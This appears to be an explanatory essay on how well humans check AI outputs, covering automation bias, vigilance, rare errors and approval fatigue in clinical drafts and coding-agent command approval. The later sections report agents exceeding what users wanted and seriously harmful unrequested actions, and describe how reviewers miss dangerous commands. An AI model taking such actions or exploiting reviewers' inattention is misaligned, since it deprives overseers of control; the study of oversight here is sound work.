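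A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

Tasks in which people caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The extra five minutes include time spent on repairs, so they overstate the time needed for checking alone. Nobody wrote the code without the agent, so we can't tell from the experiment whether proper checking was faster than writing the code by hand. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had planted the defects. In a large program, a reviewer would have much more to read before knowing what to test.

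### Diagnoses, forecasts and actions

A reviewer often can't test a diagnosis on the spot. They can check the facts behind it, such as whether a blood result belongs to the right patient, but to decide whether the conclusion follows they have to weigh the same evidence themselves, which takes about as much work as making the diagnosis. A forecast is even harder to check, because nobody can compare it with the outcome until later, and an event with a forecast risk of 10% will sometimes happen even when the forecast was good. If reviewers check properly, a model saves little time on this kind of work, so the reason to use one would have to be better accuracy.

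Checking an agent's action can take much longer than carrying it out. Deleting a folder takes a second, but finding out whether anyone still needs it might take an afternoon. People who do the work often already know whether the folder is needed, but a reviewer who sees only a request for approval may not. The reviewer needs to know what the action will change, what depends on the things it changes, and whether anyone can undo it.

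Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if an agent keeps working while it waits for approval, the reviewer may reject an action that later steps have already built on. Jarmak recommends giving reviewers something they can test, such as the result of trying the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. This is engineering advice rather than an experimental finding, but it would make many actions easier to check. It wouldn't help much with an email, since a sandbox can't show how the recipient will react.

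### Why people skip checks

Even when a good check exists, the reviewer may not use it. In many experiments, people accepted an AI's wrong answers just as often when they saw an explanation. Some researchers attribute this to cognitive biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If so, the explanations failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photo of a meal. The AI's explanation listed ingredients and their calories, and people could check those calories only by estimating them too.

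In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

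Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. People who saw the AI's route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than those who saw no route. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, the 15 people in that group accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

The experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking takes little effort or is well rewarded. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because a route through a wall is proof of an error. The highlighting made a hidden defect visible, and it is hard to see what could do the same for a question missing from a reply. Jarmak cites a later review of many studies, in which Fok and Weld similarly concluded that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer.

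People told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant, and one stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. These reports also fit the account. The programming experiment fits less well. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, people made the effort to check further, but they still missed more than half of the defects. The effort of checking may explain why so many chose a quick general check over a targeted one, but not why some looked directly at evidence of a defect and failed to recognise it.

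The account also suggests that reviewers will check less than an organisation or its patients would want. Skipping a five-minute check saves the doctor time, but the patient bears most of the harm if the reply is wrong. The doctor also has to guess how often the model errs, and will probably judge by the errors they have noticed. A doctor who misses silent defects will therefore overestimate the model and see less reason to check the next draft.

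## Automation bias: how the model's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

Reviewers skip checks partly because checking takes effort, but those who do look at the evidence may judge it differently once they have seen the model's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion, can affect even a reviewer who has plenty of time and intends to be careful.

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed a model's draft reply to a message about a sick child. The child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

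A draft like this gives the physician a starting answer, and people tend to stay too close to the answer they start from, an effect called anchoring. A physician who reads about stomach viruses first will probably ask whether a virus fits the symptoms. Vomiting fits well, but ketoacidosis can also cause it. Once the physician has a plausible answer, they have less reason to look for signs of something else, such as unusual thirst, so they stop looking early. If something still seems wrong, they have to decide whether the draft is mistaken or they have misread the case. A physician who has heard that the system is very accurate may well doubt themselves first.

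Anchoring seems to depend on whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on AI explanations, reports that clinicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion first. The researchers hadn't expected such a clear effect in experienced clinicians.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a heuristic account and an overtrust account of why people defer to machines. In the heuristic account, people use the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of working the problem out. In the overtrust account, they believe the machine is more reliable than it is. A hurried reviewer can take the shortcut while knowing that the model is often wrong, and more time would help them. It would not help a reviewer who overtrusts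 the model, because they can study the evidence at leisure and still defer to it.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists studied automation bias in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it outperformed those who had it.

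This research distinguishes commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Automation*, a report on the same line of research, compared people with and without an aid on the same events and attributed the omission errors to having the aid, not to general carelessness. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it made no mistake.

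In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions do not prevent it. Their main explanation was that people who rely on a machine give less attention to the information they would otherwise have used to check it.

Eye-tracking gives unusually direct evidence of automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists looking for breast cancer. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. They also looked at these cases less, with fewer fixations and shorter gazes.

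A physician reviewing a drafted reply can err by leaving in a wrong dose or failing to add a missing question.

### How much experience protects

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

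| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with good suggestions. With bad ones, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

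These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so there is no record of how well they would have rated the 12 images without one. Some of those images may have been difficult, and radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale anyway.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

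The experts ignored the false alarms about aneurysms, while the experts in the mammogram study often followed wrong ratings. With only nine readers, chance could explain some of the difference. The aneurysm advice is also easier to check. A mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert can see that the spot is a harmless variation in the blood vessels. A wrong rating of a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing so specific to examine.

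### Drafts and diagnoses from language models

The draft about the sick child was one of 18 that Biro and colleagues showed to 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it in the simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. The one about the child missed ketoacidosis, another misspelt a drug name, a third gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and the fourth overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

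In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

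Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would therefore count some of these replies as well checked.

The experiment has no group that answered the same messages without drafts, which makes some of the misses hard to interpret. Physicians writing from scratch might also have relied on out-of-date vaccination advice. It seems less likely that three-quarters of them would have missed textbook signs of ketoacidosis.

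Physicians trained in AI are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

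Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The averages understate the harm, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If they did as well on those as the first group did, they scored only about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among those who read the flawed advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that the course didn't fully protect them from automation bias.

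There is less evidence from live use, but it is more reassuring. The New York clinicians in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used only about a fifth of the drafts they received, so they did not send every draft by default. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. When researchers used a computer to identify from physicians' notes which physicians had received PreA's assessments, it did little better than guessing. The notes of physicians with and without the assessments also showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans.

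The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. That seems fair if it means they did not copy the assessments wholesale. But if the chatbot was usually right, physicians who followed it would have written notes similar to those of physicians who reasoned for themselves, and a few bad cases would barely change an average.

### Doubting oneself before the machine

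The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when a good system gradually fails. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal, with an AI's advice. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its answers were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

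Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that they caught, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

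Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This procedure, a type of cognitive forcing, makes people think for themselves. It did not help here, although Buçinca and colleagues had reported in 2021 that such procedures can reduce overreliance. In the last block, 52% of the final answers from participants who answered first were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away.

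The participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, and in the last block they were more accurate than the final answers. Some participants must therefore have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall in the accuracy of the final answers, because it should have affected the first answers too.

Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial classifications, even though these were no worse than before. Their confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, though they call this finding exploratory.

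Siding with the AI would have been sensible if it had still been 96% accurate. Suppose a listener is right 75% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Out of 100 recordings, the listener and the AI will disagree on 27, and the AI will be right about 24 of those. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on 50, and the listener will be right about 37 or 38 of them. The listener should then trust their own judgement, but only if they know that the AI's accuracy has fallen.

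A drop in the AI's reliability is difficult to notice from disagreements alone. In the experiment's four blocks of ten, this listener would disagree with the AI about 3, 4.5, 5 and 7.5 times. The early increase could easily come from a run of hard recordings. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

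It is less clear how far the result applies to practising doctors. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no measurable difference, but a group of 11 is too small to rule one out. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra warning sign, but it may also have confused participants.

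Telling people the outcomes of their decisions may not be enough to correct their trust in an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

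The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' ratings were most accurate where they had the best evidence. A physician who treated 89% of 30 patients saw only about three go untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. In the other group, each physician saw about 13 go untreated. By following the labels, the physicians saw too little of the evidence that would have shown the labels were wrong. A hospital could create the same problem if its staff examined only the patients a model had marked as high-risk, because they would rarely learn which patients it had wrongly marked as safe.

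### Whether a colleague's mistake would mislead as much

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, replying to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, objected that wrong advice from a human also misleads doctors, and that blanket suspicion of AI is the wrong goal. If they are right, the trial may have measured the effect of bad advice from any source.

Qazi and colleagues compared good advice from ChatGPT with a mixture of good and bad advice. They had no group that worked without recommendations, so we don't know how much of the gap in scores came from good advice raising them and how much from bad advice lowering them. They also had no group that received the same errors from a colleague, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the errors came from ChatGPT.

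Including a comparison group that gets no AI advice can considerably change estimates of automation bias. In the simulated primary care consultations mentioned earlier, physicians who never saw the AI's wrong suggestions made the same mistakes about 70% as often as those who did, so most of those errors would probably have happened anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, classes an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake on their own.

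Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested wrong advice from a person as well as from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and said the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

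When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, their marks were about 1.9 points off if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

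The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, at least when the AI's mark was harsh. But most of the error was also present when the mark was said to come from a colleague, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. How much error remained depended much more on the teachers' reluctance to depart from a mark, or on their own grading habits, than on whether the mark was said to come from the AI or a colleague.

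The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Schools might choose such teachers to supervise an AI grader. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is less certain, because teachers rated the AI's ability after they had marked the work, and on average they rated it as less able than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh.

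None of the main experiments has both of the missing comparisons:

| Experiment | Same task without advice | Same wrong advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | No | No |
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnosis | No | No |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | Yes, in one group | No |
| Goulas and colleagues, grading | No | Yes |

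In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the effects are or how long they last.

Researchers could separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its supposed source by giving the same cases to five randomly assigned groups of doctors. One group would get no advice. Each of the other four would receive either correct or incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a colleague. Comparing the doctors who got no advice with those who got wrong advice would show how much harm the advice does. Comparing the two groups that got wrong advice would show how much of that harm is specific to machines. The groups given correct advice would show how often doctors reject a good answer, and whether they do so more often when they think it came from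 an AI.

A hospital would also need to know how often its own system is wrong. If correct advice raises accuracy by *g* and incorrect advice lowers it by *l*, showing the advice helps on average when the share that is wrong is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 10 percentage points and a loss of 25, the limit is about 29%. In the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations shown to physicians in the second group were wrong. That is a good way to detect harm, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary use of ChatGPT would help them.

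### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct answers from machines. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That model is now old, but clinicians in the more recent kidney-disease experiment also passed up much of the help GPT-5 could have given them.

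People may judge machines harshly for their mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who saw an algorithm err became reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed humans, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer could therefore go from trusting a model too much to trusting it too little after noticing an error.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

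The first three figures were all wrong for about half of the participants and all right for the rest. This made no clear difference to how they judged the later figures, so a few early errors did not produce lasting distrust. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference, unlike the 50-cent reward in the maze experiments. The bonus was only £0.75, and most people could expect not to get it.

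Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them more reluctant to object, so they rejected fewer figures. As a result, they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in this group, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared after adjustment.

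Participants' knowledge mattered far more than these changes to the task. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table, the figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Telling the others to be more suspicious would not have helped them judge that figure correctly.

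Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a low opinion of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. In the fictitious drug trial, by contrast, physicians' attitudes to AI had no measurable effect on how closely they followed the labels.

Whether a sceptical reviewer does better than a trusting one depends on how often the model is wrong. In the emissions test, 57% of the scored figures were wrong, so suspicion was usually justified. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 70% of errors and spoils 4% of correct outputs, while a more trusting one catches 60% and spoils 1%. If 57% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the sceptic leaves about 188 errors, including the ones they introduce, and the trusting reviewer leaves about 232. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic leaves about 53, slightly more than the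 50 there would be with no review, and the trusting reviewer leaves about 30. The sceptic does better only when more than about 23% of the outputs are wrong.

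## Fatigue, habit and rare errors

A reviewer's catch rate can also change over an afternoon or over a year in the job. Suppose a nurse at the clinic reads 200 drafted replies in one sitting and misses a wrong dose in the 180th. The nurse may have been tired. Or, after approving thousands of harmless drafts, the nurse may have got used to pressing "send" without really reading, which psychologists call habituation. Or the nurse may have read each draft with some care but stopped looking for a wrong dose too soon because such errors are rare.

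People tend to call all three problems fatigue, although the remedies differ. A tired nurse should do better after a break. A nurse who habitually approves drafts without checking them carefully may still do so after a night's sleep. Even a well-rested reviewer who is trying hard can miss errors because they are rare, and this problem lasts as long as they stay rare.

### Watching a clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his findings in 1948. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes,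 or about once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip.

Observers missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover while they kept watching. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully.

The effect is well established, but it may not be large. Shalev calls the drop drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how tank crews and similar teams keep watch, reports a drop of about 10% in the first half hour and a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small for signals that stayed still, and that nearly all of it occurred in the first 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger losses for moving signals partly to tired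 eyes.

It is also unclear how much of the decrement is due to tiredness. Observers report a signal only when they feel sure enough, so someone who becomes more cautious will report fewer signals without getting any worse at detecting them. In many experiments, false reports fell along with correct ones as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decrement often reflects increased caution, perhaps because observers gradually learn how rare the signals are.

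In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research and show that psychologists still disagree about how to explain the decrement. Some experiments found that observers got worse at telling signals from other events, especially when events came quickly. Others found only that observers became more cautious. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of these two effects.

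A reviewer who grows reluctant to object will miss more wrong drafts but also spoil fewer correct ones. If the reviewer instead loses the ability to tell good drafts from bad, more errors will get through without that benefit.

Urging people to concentrate does not seem to help much. Mackworth told some observers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but they did no better. Others received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption, like a rest break, so the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement.

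### When there is little to find

Signals on Mackworth's clock were so brief that an observer who looked away missed them, whereas a radiologist can look at a scan for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction but notes that radiologists screening for breast cancer still face very rare targets, with three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened in North America.

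In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people miss more targets simply because targets are rare. They used an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of bags that contained a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when this share fell from 50% to 1%, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when no more than one image in ten contains one. Training does not remove this tendency to miss rare targets; *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests planted targets as a remedy, cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards.

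The usual explanation is that people give up sooner. Someone searching an image has to decide when to stop looking, and if the last hundred images contained nothing, they will probably move on quickly. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had not looked at directly. In Lijo's model of checking, it is sensible to stop earlier when errors are rarer.

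Giving up early can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wolfe and colleagues later made people respond more slowly, those people were no better at finding rare targets. Habit also plays a part in some experiments. People who have answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row may press that button before they have finished looking, so the effects of rarity and habit can be hard to separate even in the laboratory.

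Rare targets seem especially easy to miss when the searcher has only a broad idea of what to look for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. The gap narrowed when both kinds were equally common, and it disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. A reviewer looking for "anything wrong" with a letter has an even broader target.

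### From clocks and scans to text

Shalev compares the clock to proofreading, where anyone can spot a spelling mistake in one sentence but it is harder in a long text. But the vigilance decrement may be smaller in people who review letters, because the letter stays on the screen, the reader sets the pace, and each letter differs from the last. In some experiments on complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources to watch, observers showed little or no decrement over several hours, although they still missed signals. In another experiment, people who had to monitor three displays at once got worse from the first signal.

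A reviewer can also be tired for other reasons, such as a night shift. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish being awake and ready to react from being able to keep attention on one thing. Low wakefulness makes it harder to keep attention on a task, but attention can also drift in someone who is wide awake. A hospital that gives its reviewers shorter shifts may therefore still need to break up long runs of similar drafts.

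The low-prevalence effect probably carries over better, because people who review text, like those who search images, decide when to stop. Most people will read a short letter to the end, so they are more likely to cut back on checking it against other records. A doctor who hasn't found a wrong dose for months may stop opening the patient's chart to compare. This is an inference from experiments with images, and errors in text can be harder to recognise. A screener who looks straight at a weapon in a bag will usually recognise it, whereas a doctor can read a wrong sentence carefully and believe it. Reviewers would therefore miss some errors in text just as easily if those errors were common.

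Reviewing an AI agent's requests for approval is closer to watching Mackworth's clock. The requests are short and look alike, nearly all are harmless, and they can arrive quickly. In vigilance experiments, observers detected fewer signals when events came faster, even when the proportion of signals stayed the same. But a request stays open until the reviewer answers it, so the reviewer can't miss it by looking away.

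### Approving a coding agent's commands

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%.

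A high approval rate does not show that people are careless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. One user rejects all 10, along with 290 safe requests because they prefer a different action. Another user misses all 10 dangerous requests and rejects 300 safe ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise come from growing habit or from an agent that makes fewer bad requests.

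The company supports its view that many users click through requests by reflex by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This shows that the same people are willing to say no, but a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command. Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. These people had decided that the interruptions weren't worth it, which is different from failing to pay attention.

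To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

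The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The company then gave the same commands to its auto mode, which replaces the person with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start. If the fall is real, any of the three causes could explain it, because a tester who has answered 50 requests may be tired, has had plenty of practice at approving, and has learned that dangerous commands are very rare. Giving some testers a long break halfway through would have helped to separate tiredness from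 the other two causes.

The testers' low detection rate at the start of a session accounts for more of the missed commands than the later decline does. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 80%. Some may already have had a habit of approving commands, or may not have understood them. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own files are at risk might be more careful, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful too.

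Human review after the classifier would have added almost nothing. People had rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

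The company has an interest in these results, because its agent can work for longer with fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It also designed the comparison, and in its account of the experiment it does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier post is reassuring on that point, because an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. But that version also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted.

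Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

These results are strong evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about careful review. According to the earlier post, switching to the classifier is arguably worse for someone who examines every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But on August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so most of those users will now see an approval request only if the classifier has a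 problem.

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that human review "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

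Brandwine compares human reviewers to hospital staff, who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after weeks of false ones, until a real emergency goes unanswered. This is habituation rather than fatigue, since it builds up over weeks and a night's sleep does not undo it. He gave no measurements for AI review. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped checking every step. Anthropic's figures fit Brandwine's description, except that its testers weren't doing a good job even at the start.

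### How much to send to a reviewer

If a reviewer's catch rate falls as the workload grows, sending them more can reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose that someone who reviews *n* drafts a day catches this share of the errors among them:

catch rate = 0.9 × exp(−*n*/100)

The catch rate is close to 90% for a handful of drafts and falls by about 1% of its current value with each extra one. If every draft is equally likely to be wrong, with error rate *e*, the reviewer catches *e* × *n* × 0.9 × exp(−*n*/100) errors a day. That comes to about 33 times *e* for 100 drafts and only 13 times *e* for 300. With an error rate of 5%, the results are:

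| Drafts reviewed in a day | Catch rate | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 55% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 33% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 4% | 15 | 0.7 |

The number of errors caught peaks at 100 drafts, where one more draft increases the workload by 1% and lowers the catch rate by 1%. A clinic with 300 drafts a day would therefore catch more errors if its reviewer read 100 at random and let the other 200 go out unread, though it would still miss more than 13 of the 15 errors. Sorting the drafts by risk would help much more. If the clinic could identify 50 drafts that contained 12 of the 15 errors, a reviewer who read only those would catch between six and seven.

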